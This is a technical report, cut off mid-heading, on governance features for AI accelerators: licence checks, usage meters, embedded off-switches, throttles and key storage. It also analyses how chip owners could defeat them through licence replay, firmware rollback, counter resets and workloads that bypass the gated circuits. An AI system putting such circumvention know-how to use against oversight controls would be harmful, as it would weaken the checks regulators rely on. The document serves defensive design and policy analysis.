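# AI chip governance features: what standard logic can do, and what needs new sensors, packaging or process steps

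## AI chips, how they are made, and where a governance feature can enter

An AI accelerator is a chip designed for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) are the best-known examples, and Google, Amazon and AMD design others. A governance feature is a function of the chip that lets an outside party, such as a regulator or the other side of a treaty, verify or limit how the owner uses it. For example, the chip might count its own operations and stop when a signed allowance runs out, or prove its identity to a distant server. Engineers can build some of these features from the digital circuits found in every processor. Others need special memory, sensors, wire meshes or a new kind of package, which require changes by the manufacturers as well as the designer.

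An AI chip is an assembly of several parts. The logic die, or sometimes several, sits at the centre and does the computing. A die is a small rectangle of silicon that carries circuits. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the logic die, and both rest on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring that connects them. The package is the whole structure that holds these parts, connects them to a circuit board and lets heat out. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the logic wafers for the leading US designs and also joins logic to memory, using a process called CoWoS. The memory comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

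### Why an agreement might rely on features inside the chip

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual case for governing AI through computing power. Large training runs draw so much electricity that outsiders can detect them, sellers can withhold advanced chips, and anyone with access to the right records can count operations. Data and algorithms lack these properties because people can copy them at almost no cost. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, add that rules for high-end data-centre AI chips would barely affect other computing. They cite a figure showing that these chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023.

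States could monitor AI chips without building anything into them, by counting accelerators as they leave the factory and posting inspectors where the chips run. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Seven include on-site inspectors, four include on-chip verification, and three include licences enforced by the chip's firmware, the low-level code that runs the chip's own functions. In the paper's analysis, the dependable last resort is to cut the power to a whole facility. On-chip features are useful because they could make that step unnecessary, letting permitted work continue and leaving inspectors with less to do. O'Gara and colleagues expect these features to matter most between parties who cannot rely on the law to bind each other. A feature meant for an agreement between such parties therefore has to give the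 other side some of the confidence it would get from having its own inspector in the data centre.

The US Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to locate exported accelerators. By November 2026 the Senate was considering whether to add it to the annual defence bill, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Companies could comply through inspections, sworn statements or a signal from the chip. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the requirements untested and possibly unworkable. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could meet them. Nvidia put nothing in writing and has not confirmed this, so his account is weak evidence of what the company would do.

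There is better evidence that the basic technology exists. Modern GPUs can already give cryptographic proof of their identity, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, and developers have demonstrated location checks on Nvidia's H100. For the check, a server at a known place sends a signal, the chip returns an authenticated reply, and the delay gives a maximum distance between the two. The Act would cover only location and would give nobody the power to switch off a diverted chip. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require each advanced processor to verify a licence before it connects. The owner of a smuggled chip would have far more reason to attack the licence check than a location report.

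### From written design to finished package

The design of a new accelerator begins with a choice of manufacturer and process. *How a chip is designed* ranks this among the most important decisions in a project because it determines many of the others. Most designers of advanced chips own no factory. They hire a foundry, a company that manufactures other firms' designs, and commit to one of its nodes, which are generations of the manufacturing process, each with its own transistors, wiring and rules. According to Epoch AI, the four leading US designers use TSMC's 3 nm to 5 nm nodes for their accelerators. Epoch AI also notes that a design can involve several companies. Broadcom is Google's long-standing partner on its chips, and Amazon works with Marvell and Alchip.

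Engineers then write the design in a hardware description language such as Verilog, which specifies what the circuits do at each tick of the clock. The designer can still change almost everything at this stage. To add a usage counter, an engineer writes more code, and colleagues then have to test that the new circuit works and doesn't disrupt anything else.

Software next converts the text into logic gates, which it picks from a library of small standard cells for the chosen node. Physical layout follows, according to Wevolver's *ASIC Design*, an introduction for engineers. Designers position the gates and route the wires, the power supply and the clock. They also place macros, which are larger blocks such as memory arrays. Designers can position a hard macro but can't change its internal layout. They can still change the logic at this stage, but doing so gets harder as the layout progresses,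 since a late addition can force the team to move cells and check the timing again. HiPEAC's *Cybersecurity integrity of hardware supply chains* describes owners who hand the written design or the list of gates to an outside design house, which draws the layout for them.

Just before tape-out, when the design team sends the finished layout file to the foundry, the team checks that the layout matches the gates, that signals arrive on time, and that every shape obeys the foundry's design rules (BLU, *Silicon Design*, 2019). These rules let the foundry constrain the layout before manufacturing begins. A designer who wants an unusual wiring pattern has to fit it within the rules or ask for an exception.

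Changes become expensive after tape-out, when the foundry turns the design file into masks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip. Changing the transistors generally requires new masks from the bottom layer up. Designers can sometimes repair a small fault by altering only the wiring masks, provided they left spare gates in the right places, but they can rarely add a substantial new feature this way. *The Semiconductor Ecosystem* (Blank, 2022) put the average cost of taping out a 3 nm chip at $500 million, though that figure probably covers much of the design work as well as the masks. Even so, repeating a tape-out is expensive enough that a governance feature that misses one will normally wait for the next product.

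The foundry coats a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive film, projects the mask's pattern onto it, etches the exposed pattern, and repeats these steps for the next layer, according to Tampere University's *Lecture 1 Introduction*. It builds the transistors first, then adds the metal wiring on top. The foundry controls the whole process. The designer normally has little or no view of it, according to AWS's *Fabrication, packaging, and final product*.

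That blind spot matters more for a treaty than for an ordinary sale. A state that relies on a feature in another state's chips needs some assurance that the foundry built the published circuit design and added nothing. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, examined threats from design through manufacturing and found that no single countermeasure is enough. They propose layers of checks, with the strictest for the most critical chips.

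Testers check the finished wafers electrically and mark the bad dies. An assembly plant then cuts each wafer into dies, packages the good ones and tests them a last time, according to STMicroelectronics' introduction *The semiconductor*. For an accelerator, assembly includes mounting the logic and the memory stacks on the interposer. The packaging firm controls the materials and the order of the steps, and it is often also the foundry. TSMC's annual report for 2025, for example, lists masks, silicon stacking and packaging among its services, alongside wafer processing. A designer can still ask for a different package after the die is final, as long as the package fits the die and the packaging firm can run the process reliably.

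Vendors also usually personalise chips during testing, when they can burn tiny fuses on the die to record an identity, store a key or permanently disable a function. Much of the later security depends on the root of trust, the small block that holds the chip's identity key and checks its firmware. Once the package is closed, the circuits are fixed. The vendor can still change the firmware and burn any remaining fuses, and a properly working root of trust will reject code that lacks the vendor's signature.

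### Five points of entry

A governance feature can enter this sequence at five places. They are listed below in this report's own order, from the least change in manufacturing to the most. Published taxonomies sort the field in other ways. Ansari, for example, groups twenty mechanisms by whether they monitor, verify or enforce.

| Point of entry | What changes | Latest moment to add it | Who has to act |
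|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware on existing chips | Signed code on finished hardware | After sale, if the chip accepts the update | Chip vendor |
| Standard logic | The written design, using cells and memories the foundry already offers | Before tape-out | Chip designer |
| Hard macro for the node | A ready-made block in the layout | Before tape-out, if the block exists for that node | Macro supplier and designer, often with the foundry |
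| Metal layers used in a new way | Wiring that serves as a shield or sensor | Before tape-out | Designer, and the foundry if the pattern needs an exception |
| New materials or package steps | The wafer process or the assembly line | Before the manufacturer qualifies the step, that is, shows it to be reliable | Foundry or packaging firm, with the designer |

Researchers have proposed adding usage metering, for example, at several of these points. The cheapest version needs no new silicon. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory traffic and power, and new firmware could use them to meter usage for a regulator. Ansari judges this the weakest option against a determined owner, since the counters exist for debugging and firmware can access them. Its great advantage is that it can cover chips already in use. Every year of production without governance features adds to the stock of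 chips that only a retrofit can cover, and O'Gara and colleagues value retrofits highly for that reason.

Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) moves the function into standard logic. It describes a firmware off-switch as the fastest option to deploy, but one that might be defeated by a sophisticated physical attack on a single point. The alternative is to spread thousands of small security blocks through future chips, each of which checks for a current authorisation. Ansari reports that one block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would then need fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100, so silicon area is not a major obstacle. A more serious objection is that the blocks are exposed, because they lie all over the die and no single protective boundary surrounds them.

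A third design gathers the checks in one place. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a "guarantee processor" on the device that makes verifiable claims about what the AI chip has done and will do. Ansari describes it as a separate processor, inside a protected enclosure, that the chip's external traffic must pass through. One enclosure is easier to harden than ten thousand blocks, but an attacker who gets through it defeats the whole system. The processor could be ordinary logic. An enclosure that forms part of the chip's package belongs to the fifth point of entry, while a box around a finished board is a different kind of product.

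Hard macros and metal layers fall between these cases. A typical governance macro is a block of one-time-programmable memory, which keeps a key when the power is off, or a sensor that detects abnormal voltage. The supplier has to redraw and retest a macro for each process node, so it may be available on one node but not the next. An active mesh, a net of monitored wires over a sensitive area, uses the same metal as the rest of the chip but takes routing space from other signals. O'Gara and colleagues mention a more unusual option, a thin reactive film on the surface of the die that a capacitor could ignite to destroy the circuits.

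Some features fall between standard logic and new hardware, and physical unclonable functions (PUFs) are the clearest example. A PUF turns random manufacturing variation into an identifier or a key. One common type reads that variation from ordinary SRAM, the fast memory found on every processor, so it needs no new material or extra mask. But it depends on tiny differences between cells that the written design doesn't specify, and engineers have to measure how steady those differences are on each process node. Another type draws its key from the protective enclosure, so opening the enclosure spoils the key. O'Gara and colleagues caution that the SRAM type doesn't protect the rest of the chip in this way. The two types can therefore sit at opposite ends of the table, with different suppliers and different value against an attacker.

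### Adversaries and kinds of tamper protection

How far down the table a feature has to go depends on who will attack it. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, distinguishes three settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very anxious to avoid discovery. A cloud company with a reputation to protect and a legal department might fit this description. In a covertly adversarial setting, attackers will spend substantial sums but still want to stay hidden. In an openly adversarial setting, they will spend very heavily and do not care who finds out. This setting would include a state that has decided to leave an agreement and keep the chips.

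Most commercial chip security was developed for less hostile settings than AI chip governance. Apple uses it to keep unauthorised applications off the iPhone, and Google uses it to check that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) points out that the usual products are not designed to stop a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware. Chip security has historically been used mainly to protect users from outsiders, whereas a governance feature has to withstand the user, who owns the chip, controls the building and can work on the chip undisturbed for months.

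O'Gara and colleagues define four terms for physical protection. A *tamper-resistant* measure raises the cost of an attack beyond the budgets of some relevant attackers, but not all, so the term means little unless the attacker is specified. A *tamper-proof* measure is one that no relevant attacker could defeat. A *tamper-evident* measure lets an inspector notice quickly and cheaply that an attack has taken place, but does not prevent it. A *tamper-responsive* measure (they use "tamper-respondent") acts when it detects tampering, for instance by deleting keys when someone opens an enclosure. One structure can serve several of these purposes. For example, cutting the wires of a mesh may trigger an erasure and also leave visible damage. Tamper response requires a working detector and usually a power source, while tamper evidence is useful only if someone inspects the device.

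Aarne, Fist and Withers base a staged plan on these distinctions. Firmware licences would come first, as an extra precaution on exports to places with a high risk of diversion. Tamper-evident chips would follow, for use where occasional inspections are possible, and later generations would move towards tamper-proof hardware that makes inspections less necessary. The three authors estimate that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to reach adequate hardware security. Ansari argues that tamper evidence, a lower goal, is the right standard, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors verify what states do with nuclear material. Tamper evidence works well against a covert cheat, who loses a great deal by being caught. If a party cheats openly, the others can see from the broken seal that the agreement has failed, but the chip keeps computing, so the seal's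 value depends on how quickly they can act.

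## Licence checks and usage counters in firmware and standard logic

A licensing mechanism stops or slows an accelerator once its owner has used up the computing an outside authority has allowed. O'Gara and colleagues divide such a mechanism into three parts. The licence is a signed message that grants a certain amount of use, the meter measures use, and the throttle limits the chip when the grant runs out. An owner who wants unlicensed use has to defeat only one part, for example by using the same licence twice, stopping the meter or disconnecting the throttle.

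A licence can allow a set amount of work or a period of use. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a budget of floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of AI training, so that a chip needs fresh approval to go beyond a certain scale. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes licences that expire. An authority could require a licence only for particular actions, such as very large training runs, or for any use of the chip. If all use requires a licence, the authority could switch the chip off by declining to renew it. A budget needs only a counter, but an expiry date needs a clock that the owner can't slow down or set back. O'Gara and colleagues list protecting such a clock as a separate research problem.

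Throttles can be partial or complete. Under a licensing scheme in a 2024 RAND report, which Ansari summarises, a GPU without a valid licence would fall to 1% of its normal performance. Intel On Demand is a commercial precedent, requiring customers to buy licences before certain functions of a chip will work. It shows that a vendor can sell chips on these terms, but it is weaker evidence about security, because Intel's customers have contracts with the company and much less to gain from breaking the lock than a state that has lost access to AI chips.

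### A licence check in firmware

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal licence check that a vendor might send to existing chips as an update. It relies on hardware features that many chips already have, including firmware verification. When the chip starts, it checks the vendor's signature on the firmware, so the owner can't load a copy with the licence check removed.

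A signature check alone would accept older firmware that has no licence check, because the vendor signed that too. Rollback protection prevents this by storing a minimum version number on the chip that can only go up, and rejecting any firmware below it. The design also needs secure non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power and which the owner can't rewrite, to store the chip's device ID and the number of the last licence it used.

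The licence is a small file signed by the regulator. It contains the number of clock cycles granted, the ID of the one chip it applies to and its own licence number. Petrie's example grants 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about eight days on an Nvidia A100 running at 1.41 GHz.

The check works as follows:

1. When the chip starts, or when its allowance runs out, the firmware looks in memory for a licence.
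2. It confirms that the device ID matches, that the licence number is higher than any used before, that the amount is reasonable, and that the signature fits the regulator's public key. That key is part of the firmware, so the vendor's signature protects it from changes.
3. If the licence passes, the firmware records its number and then adds the cycles to the allowance.
4. The allowance falls as the chip runs. At zero the chip halts and the firmware returns to the first step.
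5. If it finds no valid licence, the chip reports an error and does no computing.

The device ID prevents an owner from using one licence on thousands of chips, and the rising number prevents a chip from using the same licence twice. In the third step, the firmware records the number before it adds the cycles. Otherwise, an owner might cut the power between the two actions and keep a licence that still looked unused.

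Petrie chose clock cycles because they closely track how long a chip is in use and because every AI chip can count them. Many chips also have several clocks, so the firmware could compare them to detect tampering with one. However, honest owners lose any unused allowance when a chip powers off. To preserve it, the chip would need memory that it can rewrite often but that the owner can't alter.

Even the licence number needs protected storage. If the chip kept it in ordinary flash memory, an owner could copy the flash contents, use a licence, and then write the old contents back. The chip would accept the licence again. Signing the stored record wouldn't prevent this, since the old record has a valid signature too. Petrie would rather use spare fuses, which nobody can restore to their earlier state. He guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits, so each licence would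 have to cover a longer period.

He also describes a way to prevent replay without keeping a record in lasting memory. Each time the chip starts, it puts random data (a nonce) into a request, which the owner forwards to the regulator. The signed reply works only for that request, so the chip and the regulator have to exchange messages at every start. With numbered licences, by contrast, the operator of a data centre with no internet connection could email a list of device IDs and load the licences that came back.

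Owners can also save up numbered licences, so a regulator that stopped issuing them in an emergency would have to wait for the stockpile to run down. Petrie proposes that the regulator issue a chip more licences only after it attests that it has used its earlier ones.

A flaw in any firmware release that the vendor signs could also let the owner skip the licence check, and any chip that still accepts that release would remain vulnerable. The vendor can fix the flaw and raise the minimum version number, but the owner has to install the fix. Chips already sold have the same problem, because they aren't subject to licensing until the owner installs the licensing firmware. Petrie suggests that governments could require owners to install the update, or make it a condition of future purchases under export rules, and that vendors could tie the warranty to it. Owners could then use attestation to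 show that their chips no longer accept the old firmware.

He estimated three months for a proof of concept and six for a more robust version, with deployment possible within a year. He called these estimates rough, since vendors publish little about how their chips work inside. Nvidia's product brief for one version of the H100 does describe firmware authentication and rollback protection, which implies some secure memory, but it doesn't specify how much of that memory is free.

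Two years later, in April 2026, Ansari still placed hardware-enforced licensing among the mechanisms that require research and development, his category for plausible ideas without working prototypes. Nvidia has deployed a verification tool, described in the section on vendors, but verifying a chip is different from withholding its computing power. There has been little progress on licensing partly because only the vendor can sign firmware for its chips, so outside researchers can publish a design for the H100 but can't install it on one.

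### Performance counters as meters

A count of clock cycles shows how long a chip has run, not what it has done. A limit on AI training would more naturally be set in operations, which accelerators already have circuits to count. These circuits, called performance counters, are small registers that add one whenever a certain event occurs, such as a memory access or an arithmetic instruction. Programmers use them to find what slows their code. According to Ansari's account of the RAND report, the H100's counters cover operations, memory traffic, power, and traffic over NVLink (which connects GPUs to each other) and PCIe (which connects a GPU to its host computer). To turn a counter into a meter, engineers would add logic that compares its count with the licence's maximum.

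O'Gara and colleagues point out that users can control and reset these counters, because a programmer measures a piece of code by setting the counter to zero, running the code and reading the result. A licence check that read the same register after a reset would show almost none of the budget used. The vendor could write firmware that blocks such resets, but the meter would then depend on the firmware, and a single flawed release could defeat it too.

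Users must not be able to alter a secure meter, and it should reset only on defined occasions, such as when a licence is renewed. One design sends the event signals to a second counter that software can read but has no connection for writing to. This is ordinary digital logic and takes very little space, but it requires a new chip, so it can't be added to accelerators already in use.

A licence that metered only a chip's floating-point units would not limit work done on its integer units, which can also multiply matrices. O'Gara and colleagues therefore list the two as separate targets for metering. Counting several things at once reduces this risk and makes tampering easier to notice. For example, if a chip has drawn full power for a week but recorded hardly any operations, something is wrong with a meter. Petrie adds that a failed comparison must have a consequence, such as the loss of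 the remaining allowance, or an attacker can keep trying.

### The embedded off-switch

Petrie's later design, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, replaces the single check in firmware with thousands of small circuits that each make the check independently. Each of these security blocks also does a simple but essential job for the chip, such as adding numbers or routing data left or right according to the first bit of an address. It does this job only while it has an allowance.

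The allowance is zero whenever the chip powers up. The block generates a random nonce, and the chip sends it to the authoriser, probably through the owner. The authoriser signs a licence for that nonce and returns it. The block checks the signature and, if it is valid, adds a set amount to its allowance. Each operation then subtracts one. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops its share of the chip's work until a new licence arrives.

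The nonce comes from a ring oscillator, a loop of gates that each turn a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. The loop has an odd number of gates, so it never settles on a value. Electrical noise makes its timing slightly irregular, and the circuit turns that irregularity into random bits. Petrie cites a published generator of this kind that needs only 70 transistors.

The design uses the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA) for the signature. The authoriser signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce one. The block therefore holds no secret for an attacker to extract. The public key is stored in mask ROM, a memory whose contents are part of the chip's physical pattern, so nobody can rewrite it after manufacture.

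A key in mask ROM is hard to replace for the same reason. If somebody stole the private key, they could license every chip that carries the matching public key. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to sign together and giving different batches of chips different keys. In mask ROM, each new key would mean changing at least one mask.

Because the block starts from zero whenever it powers up, it does not need the secure memory used in the firmware design. It keeps no record of past licences for an owner to roll back, and a saved licence is useless because it fits an old nonce. The drawback is lower availability, since every chip needs new licences after every power cut. To handle network failures, Petrie proposes issuing licences that last for days. That helps a chip that stays on during the failure, but a chip that loses power has to wait until nonces and licences can be exchanged again,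 by satellite or on a physical disk if necessary.

#### Checking the numbers

Replay protection fails if a block produces a nonce that already has a licence. Petrie puts the chance at about 10⁻²⁵. In a footnote, he multiplies 10³ blocks per chip by 10⁶ chips, two licences per block per day, and five years of 365 days, and gets about 36 × 10¹² licences. Those inputs give about 3.6 × 10¹². The printed total fits 10⁴ blocks per chip, the number in his area estimate. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible 128-bit nonces, so the chance that a new one matches an old one is about 10⁻²⁶ with a thousand blocks per chip and 10⁻²⁵ with ten thousand.

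His conclusion holds either way. Even with the larger number of blocks, the chance that any two of the nonces produced in five years would match is about two in a trillion. These figures assume that the nonces are truly random. If an attacker could bias the ring oscillators, repeats would come much sooner, so Petrie recommends combining several sources of randomness.

The number of blocks matters more for communication. Petrie expects each chip to send out about 10 kB of nonces. With one 16-byte nonce per block, a thousand blocks would produce 16 kB and ten thousand would produce 160 kB. He notes that operators of isolated data centres may worry that this traffic could carry secrets out. If a million chips had ten thousand blocks each, and each block needed two licences a day, the authoriser would have to produce 20 billion signatures a day, or roughly 230,000 every second, using some of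 the most closely guarded keys in the world.

Petrie estimates the area at 40,000 transistors per block, mostly for the signature circuit. He takes a published design of about 9,000 gates, counts four transistors per gate, and rounds up the resulting 36,000. Ten thousand blocks would then use about 0.5% of an H100's transistors. A circuit this small checks signatures slowly, but that hardly matters if licences arrive twice a day.

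This estimate is a share of the transistors, and the share of the die area may be higher. Many of a GPU's transistors sit in memory arrays, which are denser than ordinary logic, and the estimate leaves out the wires that carry nonces and licences across the chip. But even if the true figure were twice as high, it would be only 1% of the die.

#### Blocks that use other methods

Petrie proposes mixing several kinds of block on each chip, so that a flaw in one method doesn't unlock the whole chip. One kind replaces the random nonce with a block number and a count of past licences, which brings back the need for permanent memory. Another uses a secret key that the block shares with the authoriser, in case quantum computers break ECDSA.

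The most unusual kind of licence check uses stored secret bits instead of cryptography. The factory gives each block 10,000 secret bits and keeps a copy for the authoriser. A nonce selects 50 of these bits, which a valid licence must supply. Petrie assumes about 100 licences over five years, after which an attacker who had kept them all would know up to half of the bits. He calculates that the attacker would still have to guess 25 unknown bits to forge a licence, which would take about a year at one guess per second.

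That is too optimistic, because it describes a typical nonce, and an attacker can keep asking for new ones until an easy one comes up. The attacker knows half the bits on average and has an even chance of guessing each of the others, so any given bit is right three times in four. All 50 will be right about once in 1.8 million attempts, which takes about three weeks at one attempt per second. The authoriser could ask for more bits, but the block would then need to store more of them.

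### Workloads that avoid the gated circuits

A security block can stop only the work that passes through it. An owner might rewrite a program to use parts of the chip that no block controls, an attack that *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* lists as execution bypass. The attack requires no special equipment, and once someone found a route, others could copy the software. Petrie proposes auditing the physical layout to confirm that several blocks control every path for computing or moving data. The auditor would need the vendor's layout files, which are among its most valuable secrets, and would have to understand how software can combine the paths.

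How much a throttle slows a chip depends on which circuit it restricts. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) simulated an A100 running a language model and restricted different resources in turn. They measured prefill, when the chip processes the whole prompt at once, and decode, when it produces the answer piece by piece. The table gives the loss of speed when a resource fell to one eighth of normal, or when a delay grew to eight times normal. The L2 cache is a fast memory that all the GPU's cores share, while shared memory is a smaller store inside each core. Flip-flops are the one-bit storage cells of digital logic.

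| Restriction | Speed lost in prefill | Speed lost in decode | Flip-flops added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less L2 cache | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
| Slower access to the L2 cache | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
| Fewer responses from the L2 cache | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
| Fewer ports to shared memory | 63% | 17% | None |
| Slower clock for the on-chip network | 87% | 59% | Not designed |

The additions are tiny, and all four designed throttles adapt circuits that chip designers already know well. But each throttle slows at least one kind of work only mildly or hardly at all. Cutting the L2 cache to an eighth of its size, for example, would slow prefill to a fifth of its normal speed but barely affect decode. A governance throttle would therefore have to combine several restrictions or act on a clock. Combinations are less effective than they might seem, because two restrictions often slow the same step, although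 a few pairs reinforce each other.

None of these throttles comes close to switching the chip off. Throttling the network clock had the strongest effect, but it still left prefill at 13% of normal speed, compared with 1% in the RAND scheme. An owner with ten chips at 20% would still have the equivalent of two. Ma and colleagues aimed instead to slow a suspect AI system while people investigate, and a partial throttle may be enough for that. Even the slowest throttle reached its full effect in about 80,000 clock cycles, which is 57 microseconds at 1.41 GHz (the paper gives 50 milliseconds, apparently in error). The simulated tests covered running models but not training them.

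### Timing and layout

The blocks take up little area but may be hard to fit in. At 1.41 GHz, a signal has about 0.7 nanoseconds to pass through all the gates on its path before the next clock tick. If designers add a gate to a path that already needs the full time, they have to rearrange the circuit or slow the clock for everything that shares it. Petrie would put the security blocks on paths with slack, the spare time left when a signal arrives early.

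This conflicts with the audit, because the designer wants blocks where they reduce speed least, whereas the authority wants them on every path that an owner could use. The busiest arithmetic circuits are the most important to control and probably have the least time to spare. Ma and colleagues considered throttling the compute pipeline directly, but worked on the memory system instead because changes to the pipeline are expensive and affect other workloads more. Petrie's example similarly uses a switch that directs data packets, which may be a more realistic place for a block than the circuits that add numbers.

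Each block also needs a connection to send nonces and receive licences. Petrie suggests that a small processor already on the chip could manage the traffic. It wouldn't have to be secure, because a corrupt processor could delay a licence but couldn't forge one. He accepts that thousands of blocks could complicate the physical design, and that a fault in a block could lock out a legitimate user. Nobody has published a layout of an accelerator with the blocks in place, so the loss of speed and the extra design time are unknown.

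### What researchers have built

The embedded off-switch exists only as a proposal. Petrie takes his figures for its parts from published circuits, but he doesn't present a finished block, a simulation or a chip layout. Ansari likewise reports no functional prototype of on-chip metering for governance. But researchers have built smaller systems that test some of the same ideas.

*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, a Princeton undergraduate thesis (Forzani, 2026), describes an off-switch written in a hardware description language and tested on two GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. The circuit scans data on its way to memory for a 64-byte message from an outside monitor. It checks the message with a secret key and a replay counter, then disables or slows the GPU. In the tests it accepted genuine messages and rejected repeated ones. Forzani reports that the circuit takes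 up less than a millionth of a GPU's die and that a check takes about 1,376 clock cycles. Petrie's size estimate for one security block is of the same order, which makes it more believable that the circuit for a single check would take up almost no die area.

The thesis proposes the reverse of a licence: the GPU runs until a message tells it to stop. An owner who can block the message can therefore keep using the chip. Forzani tried to hide the message in ordinary sentences that only a language model could decode, but found that statistical analysis could detect those sentences. Petrie's off-switch avoids the problem by stopping the chip unless a message arrives. He chose this design because an authority can't reliably reach chips that are offline, shielded and in an unknown place.

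The most complete demonstration is *WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026), a gate that controls which jobs an accelerator may run. El-Hadedy built it on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture, and placed it in front of an unmodified matrix-multiplication accelerator. Software normally starts such an accelerator by writing a series of settings into its registers, including where to find the data and how large the matrices are, and the accelerator runs whatever job those settings specify.

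The gate stops the software from writing those settings. A separate board approves each job by encrypting its 12 register entries together with a sequence number. The gate decrypts the job, checks that it hasn't been altered, and confirms that its number is higher than any earlier job's. It then marks the approval as used and writes the settings itself. In tests with a small processor running a language model, the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs and none of the 14,700 altered or repeated ones. El-Hadedy also proved that the part of the circuit that releases jobs behaves as intended for all possible inputs.

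El-Hadedy's guarantee fails if workloads can avoid the gate, so the gate must be the only route from the processor to the accelerator's registers. This is fairly easy to arrange for one small accelerator with a single set of registers, but much harder for a data-centre GPU, which has many internal paths. In a software model, he also compared the gate with a check that approved each register entry separately. That check let through jobs that combined pieces of two approved ones. If licences ever cover particular workloads, which Petrie mentions as a future use, they will have to cover the whole workload at once.

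The gate adds about ten microseconds to the start of each job. One pass of the language model in the tests involves 210 jobs, so the gate adds about two milliseconds per pass. A large GPU can finish some jobs in a few microseconds, so the same delay would seriously slow that work unless each approval covered many jobs.

WADJET approves jobs one at a time and doesn't meter total use, so it is only part of a licensing system. It uses a secret key inside the chip, which Petrie's main design avoids. El-Hadedy doesn't consider physical attacks, but resets are a weak point even without one. A reset clears WADJET's key, the lock on that key and the record of past jobs, so anyone who could reset the circuit and load a different key could approve their own jobs. El-Hadedy therefore assumes that trusted software loads the key at start-up and that untrusted software can't reset or reconfigure the circuit.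 An owner with physical access to the chip controls its power and reset line, so guarding against that owner requires a key and a record of past use that survive when the power goes off.

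## Storing keys and counter values when the power is off

Registers and SRAM lose their contents when the power is cut, so a chip's owner can erase anything stored there, including the record of which licences the chip has already used. Mask ROM keeps its contents without power, but they are the same in every chip made from the same masks and can't be added to later. To store a unique identity or a record of past use, a chip needs memory that keeps its contents without power and that the factory or the chip can write after manufacture, which standard logic cells don't provide.

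How often a value changes determines which kind of memory can hold it. The vendor writes an identity key once. The minimum firmware version may rise a few dozen times during a product's life. The number of the latest licence rises with each new one, perhaps daily, and the unused part of an allowance changes constantly. O'Gara and colleagues judge that the configuration memory in ordinary chips nearly meets the need. Governance features would, however, rewrite it more often and need stricter control over which circuits can reach it.

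Caliptra is an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips. Any chip company can add its published code to a design, but the company has to supply the fuses that hold the chip's permanent values. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Hardware Specification*, Caliptra signals at each start that it is ready, and its processor begins to run only after the surrounding chip has copied its fuse values into Caliptra's registers. The code can be reused on a new manufacturing node, but the fuses need a new layout. An auditor would also have to check the circuits that deliver the fuse values, because Caliptra has to accept whatever values it receives.

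### Why leading-edge chips have no flash of their own

Flash would be the obvious choice because a chip can rewrite it thousands of times. A typical flash cell is a transistor with an extra, insulated gate. A high voltage pushes electrons onto that gate, and they stay there when the power is off. These electrons change how easily the transistor switches on.

Smaller memory cells hold fewer electrons. *Experimental Investigation of Programmed State Stability in OxRAM Resistive Memories* (2018) gives a figure of about 200 for a cell at the 20 nm node and a loss limit of 10% before the bit is at risk, so a cell that must keep its bit for ten years can lose only about two electrons a year.

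Flash also complicates manufacturing, because the foundry has to build the flash cells on the same wafer as the logic. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Embedded Flash Scaling Limits*, an article from around 2018, Sam Geha of the chip company Cypress estimated that embedded flash needed 8 to 13 extra masks at 40 nm and 9 to 18 at 28 nm. By then, the chipmaker Renesas had demonstrated a working flash array on 16/14 nm finFETs, the transistors with upright, fin-shaped channels that foundries use on more advanced nodes, but it didn't plan to bring it to market before 2023. The demonstration contradicts Geha's claim in the article that embedded flash couldn't be combined with finFETs.

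Weak demand probably mattered as much as physical limits. In Semiconductor Engineering's *What's Next for NOR Flash*, Vipin Tiwari of the flash supplier SST said his company had done little research on finFET versions because no customers were asking for them. Most buyers of embedded flash make microcontrollers, the small processors in cars and appliances, and older nodes suit these chips well. Designers of large processors usually put a separate flash chip on the circuit board.

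*Electronic Design* reports that nobody has found an inexpensive way to make NOR flash, the type that stores program code, on a finFET process. TSMC's *2024 Annual Report* lists embedded flash for cars at 28 nm, several generations behind the 3 nm to 5 nm nodes of current accelerators. Even if a foundry offered flash on those nodes, an accelerator designer would pay for many extra masks to store a few hundred bytes.

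### How far MRAM and RRAM have come

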